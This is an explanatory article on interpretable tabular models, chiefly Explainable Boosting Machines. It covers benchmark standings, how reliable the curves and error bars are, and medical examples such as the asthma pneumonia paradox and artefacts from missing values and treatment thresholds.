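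Tabular foundation models now hold the top places on the TabArena leaderboard. These neural networks are trained in advance on a huge number of tables and can then predict from a new table without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes one trained entirely on artificial data. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which copied the leaderboard on 10 June 2026, lists ratings of 1673 for TabPFN-3, 1433 for LightGBM and 1272 for the EBM, which ranks 16th of 18. The gap between TabPFN-3 and the EBM corresponds to TabPFN-3 winning 91% of the time. LightGBM's rating fell by about 100 points in a year, but ratings are relative, so its predictions did not necessarily get worse.

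These rankings come from random splits, where the test cases resemble the training cases. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 methods on 142 datasets, some of which required predictions for groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. The foundation models did best on small datasets, but older tree-based and neural methods beat them on grouped data and on datasets with over 100,000 rows. The benchmark included neither the EBM nor TabPFN-3. According to Prior Labs, TabPFN-3 beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours on datasets of up to a million rows.

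The EBM still performs at or near the top among readable models. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested nine readable methods on 137 datasets with numeric outcomes and seven on 79 datasets with yes/no outcomes. For numeric outcomes, the EBM had the best average rank by a clear margin, although its scores were not significantly better than those of symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. For yes/no outcomes, it slightly outperformed a group of methods whose results were hard to distinguish. It also stayed in the top three for numeric outcomes when the test cases had outcomes in a range missing from the training data.

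In some applications, an EBM loses almost no accuracy. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, predicted defaults on loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. They used XGBoost to find the ten most important of about 87 features, then trained an EBM on those ten. The EBM was about as accurate as XGBoost with all the features. Dropping the other features is a drawback when checking for bias, though, because the remaining ten can pick up their effects.

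Foundation models may eventually become readable too. According to *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), a 2024 model called GAMformer was the first to produce the curves of an additive model in a single pass. For now, an EBM is usually somewhat less accurate than the best black box.

### Equal accuracy, different curves

The COMPAS data used by Chang and colleagues cover 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with six features each. The models predict whether a defendant actually reoffended. The EBM had an AUC of 0.743, the greedy EBM 0.745, splines 0.743 and the fused lasso 0.742. These differences are much smaller than the variation between random splits of the data, about 0.015.

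Their curves nevertheless differ. The EBM shows an effect of race and the splines show a strong one, while the greedy EBM shows almost none. For the length of a defendant's stay in jail, the fused lasso's curve is flat, while the spline's rises steeply. Someone who chose the most accurate model would pick the greedy EBM, which leads by only 0.002, and might conclude that race made no difference.

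The greedy model may be using correlated features in place of race, and Chang and colleagues say there is no easy way to judge which curve is closer to the true causal effect. They recommend the ordinary EBM for finding possible bias, since an effect that appears in a graph can at least be investigated. Their EBM was boosted on one feature at a time in strict rotation, so an auditor who relies on this result should turn off the greedy steps in InterpretML's current default.

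To measure how widely a model spreads its predictions over the features, they defined feature density:

1. Remove every curve from the fitted model, so that only the starting value is left, and measure the test error.
2. Put back the curve that reduces the validation error most, and measure the test error again.
3. Repeat until all the curves are back.
4. Rescale the errors so that the first is 100 and the last is 0, and take the average height of the resulting graph.

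Suppose a model has four features and the rescaled errors are 100, 40, 10, 0 and 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives an average height, or density, of 25. The density would be 50 if each feature removed an equal share of the error, and close to the minimum if a single feature removed nearly all of it.

The average density over the ten datasets was 20.4 for the EBM, 19.3 for splines, 18.8 for boosted stumps, 17.2 for the fused lasso and 16.2 for the greedy EBM. This is the expected order, but the measure is too coarse to reveal a missing race effect, because the strongest features dominate it and race is one of the weaker ones. On the COMPAS data, every method scored between 17.0 and 18.3, even though some of them estimate different race effects.

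### Losses in small groups

A model that ignores a weak feature may predict less well for the few people to whom it matters. Chang and colleagues tested this with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better. The table shows how much the loss rises or falls, relative to the ordinary EBM, in the greedy EBM and in an EBM trained without race:

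| Group | Defendants | Greedy EBM | EBM without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,172 | +0.49% | +0.10% |
| Black | 3,175 | +0.72% | +0.06% |
| White | 2,103 | −0.02% | −0.01% |
| Other | 343 | +1.45% | +0.31% |
| Asian | 31 | +6.48% | +6.08% |
| Native American | 11 | −2.26% | +1.39% |

The large percentages are for very small groups. The average loss for Asian defendants rose from 0.470 to 0.500, which adds up to 0.93 over 31 people. One person could account for all of this, since their loss would rise by ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92, if the greedy model gave their actual outcome a probability of 20% and the ordinary EBM gave it 50%. For the 11 Native American defendants, the total difference is what we would see if the greedy model gave one person's actual outcome a probability of 58% instead of 50%. These two rows are therefore not evidence that the greedy model is worse for Asian defendants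 or better for Native Americans. The figures for Black and white defendants are based on thousands of people and differ by less than one percentage point.

Census data on the incomes of 32,561 people give somewhat stronger support. The greedy EBM's loss was 5.27% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, and 19.05% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". Removing race from the ordinary EBM raised that group's loss by only 1.04%, so most of the 19% must come from how the greedy model handles the other features. The general warning is reasonable, since a model can perform badly on a small group without much effect on its average accuracy, but these two datasets don't show how often this happens or how large the harm is.

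### Tests against known curves

With real data, nobody knows the true curves. Chang and colleagues worked around this by keeping the real features and replacing the outcomes. They fitted five kinds of additive model (an EBM, boosted stumps, splines, the fused lasso and logistic regression) to a dataset, treated each in turn as the truth, and used it to generate new outcomes. They then refitted every method to these outcomes and measured the average distance between the fitted curves and the true ones.

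A method does best when the truth comes from a model of its own kind. To allow for this, the comparison uses each method's worst score across the five versions of the truth. On each version, the most accurate method gets 100 and the least accurate gets 0. The averages over six datasets were:

| Method | Worst-case recovery |
|---|---|
| Fused lasso | 53.8 |
| Boosted stumps | 52.2 |
| EBM | 38.1 |
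| Splines | 35.1 |
| Greedy EBM | 22.8 |
| Logistic regression | 20.3 |

The scale only compares methods with each other, so the EBM's score of 38.1 doesn't mean that it recovered 38% of the truth. Its average includes a zero on the breast cancer data, which has only 569 cases. Without that dataset, its average rises to 45.7, still below the fused lasso (59.9) and boosted stumps (56.6).

The most important result for anyone reading a curve is that trees can produce sharp features without any threshold in the truth. When outcomes for MIMIC-II were simulated from a smooth spline model, the EBM and the boosted stumps still learned an abrupt jump at a systolic blood pressure of 225 and a drop at 175. In the real data, the EBM has dips near these same values. The study attributes them to doctors' treatment thresholds, which may be right, but sharp features at these values aren't enough to show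 that.

Some steps in an EBM's curve are unavoidable because the curve is constant within each bin, as *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) points out. Splines instead smooth over real jumps. They also had the largest mismatch between accuracy and recovery of the true curves, so a good AUC is weak evidence that a spline model's curves are right.

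### Do the results favour trees?

Chang and colleagues conclude that tree-based additive models are the most trustworthy. They rank five methods on six criteria, with 1 as the best rank, and add up the ranks. The first row below gives their totals, and the other rows leave out some of the criteria:

| Criteria counted | EBM | Boosted stumps | Fused lasso | Splines | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
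| All six | 12.5 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 25.5 |
| Without feature density | 11.5 | 9 | 12 | 19.5 | 23 |
| Without feature density or anomaly detection | 10 | 7.5 | 9 | 15 | 18.5 |
| Only the two measures of faithfulness to the data | 7 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 10 |

The EBM ranks first only if high feature density counts as an advantage. That is a sensible choice for an auditor looking for hidden effects, but someone who wants a short explanation might prefer low density. The ranks for anomaly detection come from looking at graphs, mainly of two oddities in MIMIC-II. Without the feature density and anomaly detection criteria, the fused lasso ranks above the EBM.

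The last row counts only statistical bias (the error that remains after averaging models trained on different samples) and the worst-case recovery score. The EBM ties with splines on these two measures. Adding up ranks also treats every gap as equal. The EBM ranks first on accuracy and the fused lasso fourth, but their AUCs differ by only 0.002.

Boosted stumps hold first or second place in every row, so the table supports at least one tree-based method, though not trees in general. The greedy EBM, which also uses trees, had the lowest feature density and a poor recovery score, but the summary table leaves it out. The study came out of an internship at Microsoft Research, and Caruana, who helped develop the EBM, co-wrote it. For audits, the study's results are a good reason to use an EBM that cycles through the features in a fixed order and to compare it with at least one other method, but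 not to trust the EBM's curves more than the fused lasso's.

### Why correlated features make curves unstable

The problem is easiest to see in linear regression. If two features have a correlation of r, the variance of each one's estimated weight is 1/(1−r²) times what it would be without the correlation. For r = 0.95, this factor is about 10, so each weight's standard error is about 3.2 times as large. But the variance of the sum of the two weights (with both features on the same scale) is about half of what it would be for uncorrelated features. The data therefore determine the joint effect well but contain little information about how to divide it between the two features.

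The curves for related features can also change from one sample to another. Creatinine and blood urea nitrogen both reflect how well the kidneys work, so the way a model divides the risk between them might depend on which patients were in the sample. Their combined contribution for a typical patient would hardly change.

When an EBM cycles through the features in a fixed order, its curves vary less between refits because it divides the effect in roughly the same way each time. But the algorithm determines that division, so the curves can look stable even when the data contain no information about how to divide the effect, as with the duplicated weight columns.

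### What the error bars measure

The spread among bags helps identify regions with few cases, where the curves diverge, but it has three weaknesses as a margin of error.

Error bars based on the spread among bags can be much too narrow because the bags overlap. If each bag is a random 85% of the cases, any two share most of their data, so models trained on them vary less than models trained on separate samples would. For a simple average, the standard deviation among such bags is √(0.15/0.85), or about 0.42, times the true standard error. The factor may be different for a boosted curve.

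The error bars also leave out any error that the bags share. If the steps are too coarse or training stops too early, every bag has the same fault, and the error bars can be narrow around a wrong curve. The choice of algorithm also affects every bag, so on the COMPAS data, the ordinary EBM and the greedy EBM could each have narrow error bars around quite different race effects.

Finally, each error bar applies to one point on one curve. With 95% intervals at 20 independent points, there is a 64% chance that at least one interval misses the true value. A model with 46 curves has far more than 20 points where a surprising result could appear.

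### Intervals from averaged trees

The running average of trees that Fang and colleagues proposed makes it possible to replace the spread among bags with a formula. With step size λ, the update for tree number b is

new curve = (b−1)/b × old curve + λ/b × new tree

Each tree counts for less as b grows, and the curve settles down to a fixed limit. In the simplest case, with one feature and trees that can fit the residuals exactly, the limit f must equal λ times the residual:

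f = λ(y − f), so f = λy/(1+λ)

With λ = 1, the curve settles at half its correct height. The method corrects this by multiplying the curve by (1+λ)/λ. A second version avoids the shrinkage by leaving out a feature's own trees when computing that feature's residuals.

The limit is a form of kernel ridge regression, a standard method whose predictions are weighted sums of the training outcomes. Here the weights depend on how often the trees put two cases in the same leaf. Once the weights r₁, r₂, … for a point on a curve are known, so is its margin of error. For the second version, the 95% interval is

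curve height ± 1.96 × σ × √(r₁² + r₂² + …)

where σ is the estimated standard deviation of the noise in the outcomes. If the height were simply the average of 100 cases, each weight would be 0.01 and the square root would be 0.1, which gives the familiar standard error of an average, σ/10. The square root shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the width of an interval takes eight times as much data.

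The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The true relationship is additive, with no interactions.
- Each true curve has a limited slope, which rules out sudden jumps.
- The noise has the same variance for every case, and the outcome is numeric. Yes/no outcomes such as death or reoffending are left for future work.
- The choice of where to split a tree does not depend on the outcomes used to set its leaf values, and the process that generates the splits eventually stops changing.
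- Features overlap only weakly. The first version needs them to be almost unrelated. The second needs the overlap between any two features, measured from 0 to 1, to stay below 1/(p−1), where p is the number of features. With 46 features, the limit is about 0.02.

Medical and criminal-justice data are likely to violate several of these assumptions. Fang and colleagues report that their methods tend to work well even without the ones about tree structure, and that checks of the overlap condition gave plausible results.

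They tested the second version on artificial data with 1,000 cases and compared it with an EBM refitted on 250 bootstrap samples, which are random samples drawn with replacement. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain their target, and it should be 95%:

| Features | Method | RMSE | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Bootstrapped EBM | 0.514 | 29.0% | 0.386 |
| 5 | Averaged trees | 0.661 | 95.1% | 2.609 |
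| 20 | Bootstrapped EBM | 0.583 | 51.1% | 0.801 |
| 20 | Averaged trees | 1.004 | 94.8% | 3.901 |

The bootstrap's coverage is very low, probably because the test compares two different kinds of interval. The EBM's squared error rises only from 0.264 with 5 features to 0.340 with 20, which suggests that about 0.24 of it is noise in the outcomes that no model could predict. If the errors follow a normal distribution with an RMSE of 0.514, an interval of ±0.193 will contain 29% of them, exactly the coverage in the table. So the targets were probably new, noisy outcomes. A bootstrap interval describes uncertainty about the average outcome and leaves out the scatter of individual cases around it, so even a perfect one would fail this test.

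In the same table, the new method's RMSE is 29% higher than the EBM's with 5 features and 72% higher with 20. On three of four real datasets, its RMSE is within 0.005 of the EBM's. On the fourth, the reported RMSE is 0.142 for the new method and 0.013 for the EBM, which is either a large loss of accuracy or a misprint. Coverage on real data is between 94.8% and 95.6%, but this too can only be coverage of outcomes, since nobody knows the true curves.

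The evidence for the curves themselves comes from a simulation with four features, in which Fang and colleagues found good coverage for each curve. This is encouraging, and the intervals take only seconds to compute, but it is not yet enough evidence to rely on them for data with many correlated features. An audit also needs intervals for the difference between two models' curves, which the method doesn't directly provide.

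### Deciding whether a bump is real

No single test can settle whether a bump in a curve reflects the data or the fitting method. These checks, roughly in order of effort, catch the main causes of false bumps:

1. **Count the cases under the bump.** For a yes/no outcome with risk p, the standard error of the log-odds in a group of n cases is about 1/√(np(1−p)). With 100 patients and a risk of 10%, this is 0.33, so a bump of 0.3 could easily be noise. With 2,500 patients it is 0.07.
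2. **Compare the height of the bump with the error bars.** Allow for the fact that overlapping bags make the bars too short, and that a search through dozens of curves will turn up some bumps by chance.
3. **Refit on separate data.** Split the cases into halves, or by year or hospital, and fit a model to each part. A real bump should reappear in about the same place. Changing only the random seed is a weaker check, because the data stay the same.
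4. **Change the bins and the size of the trees.** If the bump moves with the edges of the bins, the binning probably caused it.
5. **Fit another kind of additive model.** A bump that also appears with splines or the fused lasso is more credible. If a sharp jump is missing only from the spline, this is weak evidence against it.
6. **Look for the effect in other curves.** Remove the features that correlate most strongly with this one and refit, then do the same with strict turns instead of greedy steps. If the bump grows, shrinks or moves to another feature, report the joint effect of the correlated features instead. Purify any heat maps that include the feature first, since part of its effect may be there.
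7. **Simulate a world without the bump.** Replace the curve with a smooth version, use the edited model to generate new outcomes for the same cases, and refit. Repeat this many times. If bumps of similar size often appear at the same place, as the jump at 225 did in the blood-pressure simulation, the original one needs no further explanation.
8. **Ask how the values were recorded.** Someone who knows the data may recognise a default value, a rounded measurement or a change in treatment at that point. Such a bump can be real in the records and still say nothing about the effect of the feature itself.

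## Reading a medical model for patterns that could harm patients

Many odd shapes in a medical model's curves come from treatment. Hospital records show how patients fared after doctors had judged how ill they were and treated them accordingly, so a model trained on those records predicts how patients fare with that care. But a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know how each patient would fare without hospital treatment.

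### The pneumonia data

Caruana and colleagues fitted their 2015 model to the 14,199 pneumonia patients from the 1997 comparison, with the same division into 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing. The 46 features cover what a doctor learns from the patient's history, an examination, laboratory tests and a chest X-ray. In all, 1,542 patients (10.86%) died. The team also fitted a model to a much larger set of records, to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. These are the AUCs on the test patients:

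| Method | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (ordinary boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairwise terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive models did best on the pneumonia data, but by small margins. The test set includes only 451 deaths, so each AUC has a standard error of about 0.01. The lead over the random forest is probably still real, since Chang and colleagues later got average AUCs of 0.853 for an EBM without pairwise terms and 0.845 for a random forest over five random splits of the same data. Much of the lead over logistic regression seems to come from the shape of the additive models' curves. When Caruana and colleagues replaced the continuous values with the ranges that doctors had drawn up in the 1990s,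 the additive model's AUC fell by about 0.01.

### Why asthma seems to protect patients

The model predicts a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for otherwise similar patients, as the rule-based system did two decades earlier. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted an EBM to the same data and found that asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%. This would lower a patient's risk from the baseline of 10.86% to 8.9%.

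Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the original team took the rule to its medical members. They said it was probably a true pattern, as Caruana recalled in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients and may send them straight to intensive care. Together, these responses could bring their death rate below the average.

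Suppose, for example, that 16% of asthma patients would die with ordinary hospital care, compared with 11% of other patients. Intensive care halves the risk for asthma patients to 8%, and 90% of them receive it. Their observed death rate is then 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 16% = 8.8%. A model that predicts 8.8% for them is accurate, and it ranks them as being at lower risk than other patients. If a hospital sends them home on that basis, they lose the intensive care that lowered their death rate, and their risk goes back up to 16% or more.

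Testing on held-out patients can't reveal the problem, because doctors gave those patients the same care. A model that rated asthma as dangerous would score worse on the test.

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) described the project's rule-learning system and noted that the database covered only hospital patients. Relying on a model trained on it means assuming that low-risk patients would do as well at home. One version of the rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, and only 15 of them (1%) died. That met the doctors' safety target, but all 1,521 were hospital patients. The team planned to check the assumption on another study's data, which included people treated at home.

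The asthma pattern could also have a different explanation, because the data cover only hospital patients. If doctors admitted people with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild, but sent home others who were equally ill, the asthma patients in the database would be less ill on average. The other 45 features correct for some of this difference, but probably not all. The 2015 paper doesn't report how many asthma patients went to intensive care, so the usual explanation rests on the doctors' judgement. Under either explanation, the lower figure is not evidence that people with asthma would be safe at home.

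The lower risk estimate for asthma patients is right for some purposes. Caruana points out that an insurer deciding how much money to set aside needs the death rate under current care, and a model that raised the risk for asthma would give it a worse estimate.

### Chest pain and chronic lung disease

The rule-based system found the asthma pattern but missed others. Caruana and colleagues noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk in the additive model. In Lengerich and colleagues' model, lung disease lowers the odds of death by 18% and chest pain by more than 30%, a larger effect than asthma's. Caruana suspects a similar cause, since people who already have a serious condition tend to have a doctor and get care quickly. The 2015 paper recommends investigating these patterns before changing the model.

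The chest-pain feature shows why that is necessary. In their 1997 study, Cooper and colleagues list it as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia can cause. If this is what the hospitals recorded, the feature describes a symptom of the current illness and has little to do with past heart trouble. The pain may have sent people to hospital sooner, or it may be more common in a type of pneumonia that kills less often. None of the 46 features records how long a patient waited before seeking help, so the model can't distinguish between these explanations.

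### Zeros that stand for "normal"

The heart-rate curve shows high risk at 10 to 30 beats per minute and again from 125 to 200, as expected. Between these ranges it is flat, but at a raised level. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports that any heart rate from 38 to 125 adds 0.22 to the log-odds, while a heart rate of zero subtracts 0.04, so the model assigns more risk to a normal heart rate than to no heartbeat.

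No patient in the data has a recorded heart rate between 38 and 125. The entry is zero for 91% of patients, which means their heart rate was either normal or not recorded. The model had no cases to learn from in the normal range, so its prediction there carries over from the abnormal values on either side.

Chen and colleagues write that previous users of the data had not noticed this, although a note in Cooper and colleagues' paper explains that the database enters zero both for normal values and for values that do not appear in the medical record. The consequence for heart rate seems to have gone unnoticed until someone plotted the curve.

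The model works as long as future records follow the same rule. If a hospital entered a true heart rate of 80 for a patient otherwise at the baseline, the model would wrongly predict a risk of 13.2% instead of 10.5%. This error would affect almost everyone with a normal pulse, and no test on the original data could detect it, because that data contains no heart rates in the affected range.

Zeros in other features are informative too. The model predicts a lower risk for patients whose blood urea nitrogen is zero, presumably because a zero means the test wasn't done, and doctors rarely order it for people who look well. Chen and colleagues found some support for this in the MIMIC-II intensive-care records, where they trained EBMs to predict which values would be missing. A urea measurement was more likely to be missing when the patient's temperature was normal.

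### Jumps at 67 and 86

Predicted risk is flat from age 18 to 50, rises slowly until 66, then climbs quickly and levels off in the late eighties. It jumps slightly at 67 and 86, and drops above 100.

Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 may reflect retirement. Many Americans at that time retired at about 65, which could change how active they were, what health insurance they had and how early they saw a doctor. The error bars are fairly narrow at this age, which makes the jump more credible but doesn't show whether retirement or something else caused it.

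The jump at 86 is harder to explain. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realising it, or the jump may be an artefact, since the error bars are wider there. The paper suggests fitting the model to another sample to see whether the jump reappears. It treats the drop above 100 as probable overfitting, because very few patients are over 95.

In his slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana gives the rule of thumb that jumps at round numbers are "almost always due to human/social/policy effects". Neither 67 nor 86 is a round number, but the rule could still apply at 86, the first age past 85. It would apply at 67 only if the effect of turning 65 took two years to appear.

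### Age and cancer together

The heat map for age and cancer is highest for the youngest cancer patients and falls with age, while the risk for patients without cancer rises with age. Its values range from about −0.2 to +0.5, and +0.5 multiplies the odds of death by 1.65. These values are added to those from the separate curves for age and cancer.

Caruana and colleagues think the pattern comes from childhood cancers that doctors had not cured by the time the patient turned 18. The model can't be used to confirm this because its inputs include the patient's current age and whether they have cancer, but not when it was diagnosed. A simpler possible explanation is that pneumonia seldom kills healthy 25-year-olds, so a serious disease can multiply their odds of dying many times over, whereas 85-year-olds are already at high risk. Most of the patients are between 60 and 90, so the most striking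 part of the heat map is probably based on few people.

### Reading one patient's risk of readmission

The readmission model is too large for anyone to read in full. It has 3,956 features, drawn from laboratory tests, doctors' notes and earlier hospital stays, and 500 pairwise terms. The team trained it on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 from 2013. Overall, 8.91% of patients returned within 30 days.

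Caruana and colleagues therefore read it one patient at a time, sorting the terms by how much each adds to that patient's log-odds. Their Patient 2 has a predicted risk of 92.64% (the text of the paper has 93.64%, but the figure shows 92.64%). The six largest terms are all drugs from the patient's last stay:

| Drug | Use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Prednisone | Suppresses the immune system | +0.3334 |
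| Etoposide | Chemotherapy | +0.3144 |
| Mesna | Accompanies chemotherapy | +0.2536 |
| Doxorubicin | Chemotherapy | +0.2451 |
| Dexamethasone | Suppresses the immune system | +0.2102 |
| Ondansetron | Relieves nausea from chemotherapy | +0.1830 |
| Total | | +1.5397 |

These six terms alone multiply the odds of readmission by e^1.54, or about 4.7, rather than tripling them as the paper says. Starting from 8.91%, they would raise the risk to only 31%. Reaching 92.64% takes a total of +4.86 in log-odds, so about two thirds of the increase comes from terms outside the top six. A doctor who sees only the short list learns something true about the patient but could easily overestimate how much of the prediction it explains.

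The model has learned only that patients who receive large amounts of these drugs often come back. The paper infers from the drugs that the cancer may not be responding to treatment, but some of these patients may be returning for the next round of chemotherapy.

For Patient 1, whose risk is 93.26%, the four largest terms come from counts of hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three months. The counts overlap, since a stay last month appears in all four, so the sum of the terms is more meaningful than any one of them. That sum is +1.11, which triples the odds.

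Patient 3 has a risk of 8.73%, close to the average. The six largest increases add up to only +0.20, and decreases elsewhere in the model cancel them out. One of this patient's terms is called "malignant adenomatous neoplasm", although the paper describes it as a benign abdominal tumour.

Some of the model's other patterns resemble the asthma problem. A few recent outpatient visits raise the risk of readmission, but 100 to 200 in a year lower it. Many patients with that many visits are on dialysis and come to the hospital once or twice a week, and the paper attributes their lower risk to this regular care. Age has little effect, adding only about 0.03 for people of 90 and over, and one possible reason is that some very old patients die at home. They count as not readmitted, so a low risk of readmission isn't a reliable sign of good health.

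### Averages in place of missing values

MIMIC-II contains a fault related to the heart-rate zeros but harder to repair. One of its features is the P/F ratio, the oxygen pressure in a patient's blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air they breathe. A low ratio means the lungs are working badly. Predicted risk falls as the ratio rises, but it also drops sharply at a single value. Chang and colleagues found the drop at 332 and Chen and colleagues at 323.6, perhaps because they prepared the data differently. Both identify this value as the average ratio. About 60% of patients had no measurement, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average of the rest.

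Doctors tend to skip this test when a patient seems to be breathing well, so patients without a measurement are mostly at lower risk. About 14,700 of the 24,508 patients in the dataset have no measurement, and they all sit at the same point on the curve. The few patients whose measured ratio was about 323 also sit there, so they get the same low predicted risk even though their lungs are impaired. These errors barely lower the model's average accuracy, because it is right about the 14,700.

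Only some fitting methods show the drop. In Chang and colleagues' comparison, the EBM and the fused lasso showed it, while the spline smoothed it out and underestimated the risk for all patients with values from 300 to 600.

Chen and colleagues automated the search for such faults. Filling in missing values with a feature's average leaves that average unchanged, so the bin to check is the one that contains it. Their program measures how sharply each curve bends at every bin and flags a feature if the bin containing its average is among the most extreme 5%. It flagged 4 of the 13 continuous features in MIMIC-II.

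More elaborate ways of filling gaps don't necessarily help. MissForest predicts each missing value from the patient's other features with a random forest, and the nearest-neighbour method uses the average of the most similar patients. Both spread the filled-in values over a wide range, so no single spike reveals them. Chen and colleagues argue that this could do more harm than filling every gap with the average. They believe the missing ratios were mostly near 1,000, but both methods filled in lower numbers.

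But a true value near 1,000 seems unlikely. A healthy person has a blood oxygen pressure of roughly 80 to 100 mmHg, and air is 21% oxygen, which gives a ratio of about 380 to 480. The filled-in values may therefore be closer to the truth than the paper assumes. Filling them in would still group patients who seemed well with patients whose doctors were worried enough to order the test.

Caruana advises fitting the first model with a separate code for missing values. *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning* (2024) similarly recommends models that accept missing values directly. The clinicians it studied dealt with gaps in a patient's data by relying on the values they had and on medical intuition. A separate code distinguishes patients whose value is missing from those whose value was measured, but the risk the model attaches to that code depends on which patients the hospital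 measures. If a hospital began to measure the P/F ratio of every patient, the low risk attached to "missing" would no longer apply to anyone.

### Treatment thresholds

Chang and colleagues' MIMIC-II model has dips near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. They attribute these to doctors starting or stepping up treatment at those values, which would make patients just above a threshold do better than patients just below it. But their simulation showed that an EBM can learn similar patterns from a smooth curve, so the dips alone are weak evidence for this explanation.

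Suppose the untreated risk of death rises steadily from 10% when a measurement is 100 to 20% when it is 200. If every patient at 150 or above receives a treatment that cuts the risk by 40%, the observed risk climbs to 15% just below 150, drops to 9% at 150 and then climbs to 12% at 200. A patient at 200 appears safer than one at 140, whose risk is 14%. If doctors apply the threshold loosely, the sudden drop becomes a gradual decline.

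Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight combinations of treatment effect and doctors' behaviour and got these same two shapes, a sudden jump and a peak followed by a decline. They then wrote a program to find them in an EBM's curves. To test for a jump, the program replaces the step with a short sloping line and measures how much worse the curve fits the outcomes. It doesn't refit the rest of the model around the line, so the test is probably biased towards finding jumps.

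They applied the program to three versions of the MIMIC records, all from intensive care at one Boston hospital. The clearest result is for blood sodium. Predicted risk rises on both sides of the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L, but it falls again from 150, and patients above 155 have a lower predicted risk than patients at 145. The newest version, MIMIC-IV, also records treatments, and patients with sodium above 150 received more water and electrolytes. This is better evidence than the blood-pressure dips because the treatment records are separate from the curve they are used to explain.

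If the explanation is right, using the curve to set priorities would be dangerous, because it would move patients with extremely high sodium down the list when they need treatment most. The curve could still help a doctor, who might conclude from it that the treatment works and ask whether patients with sodium at 147 should have it too. The curve doesn't show whether they would benefit, since a treatment that helps severe cases may do little for mild ones.

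The pattern is less clear for creatinine, a marker of kidney function. In MIMIC-IV, risk is highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL and falls sharply above that range. Lengerich and colleagues link the fall to continuous dialysis, whose use rises abruptly at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. The rise at 6 fits their explanation, but the rise at 3 occurs where risk is highest. People on long-term dialysis can also have very high creatinine without being acutely ill, which would lower the average risk at the top of the range regardless of the treatment they received in intensive care.

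Some of the jumps have faded over the years. Risk rose steeply between urea levels of 20 and 35 mg/dL in the oldest version, but the rise is much smaller in the newest. Jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60 have also become smoother, although one at 80 remains. The paper attributes these changes to better care. The sodium pattern appears in all three versions, but the versions are not independent samples, because MIMIC-III includes the patients from MIMIC-II.

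### EBMs in recent clinical studies

Hospitals differ in their treatment thresholds and recording habits, so the most informative test of a medical EBM is external validation, which means testing it on patients from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Several recent studies rely on weaker tests.

In *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026) used 387,407 emergency visits to the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data to predict which patients doctors would admit. They trained on patients from 2008 to 2016 and tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. Two hours after arrival, the readable EBM was nearly as accurate as ordinary boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.817 against 0.821. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.742. Testing on later years is harder than testing on a random sample, but the test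 patients came from the same hospital and record system.

The study's outcome is the decision to admit, so its model describes whom doctors admitted, including any patients they could safely have sent home. The researchers acknowledge this. They also filled missing values in continuous features with the median, which can produce the same kind of false dip as filling them with the average. They report a bend in the risk curve at five home medications. Doctors commonly use five as the cut-off for "polypharmacy", so the bend may partly reflect how doctors think about patients who take many drugs.

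*Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery* (2026), a study of heart damage around the time of an operation, also trained an EBM on earlier patients (2014 to 2021) and tested it on later ones (2022 and 2023).

*Explainable Boosting Machine in Sepsis Prediction Using Platelet Metabolomics* (2026) had only 39 participants, all from one centre. Its EBM had the highest AUC of the models compared, 0.864, but with a 95% confidence interval of 0.736 to 1.000. The EBM wrongly flagged 4 of the 14 people without sepsis, so one more or one fewer error would change that rate by about seven percentage points. The researchers call the results exploratory. With so few people, the individual curves are even less certain than the AUC.

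### From a curve to a cause

*Exploring the optimal age for total knee arthroplasty to minimize risk* (2026) used EBMs to study how age relates to death, readmission and repeat surgery after a knee replacement. The study trained the models on 70% of a statewide group of patients and tested them on the other 30%. Such a model can show how outcomes vary with age among people who had the operation. Finding the best age to operate is harder, because surgeons choose their patients, and an 80-year-old who gets a new knee is probably fitter than most people of 80. The curve also compares 62-year-olds with different people who are 72, so it doesn't directly show whether a 62-year-old should have the operation now or in ten years.

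The associations in a medical EBM depend on the care that patients received. Any explanation of what caused them is a hypothesis that can't be checked from the curve alone. For asthma, one could compare how soon patients with and without it reached intensive care, then check whether the difference in risk disappears among patients who had the same care. Some doubt would remain, because doctors choose treatments partly for reasons they don't record.

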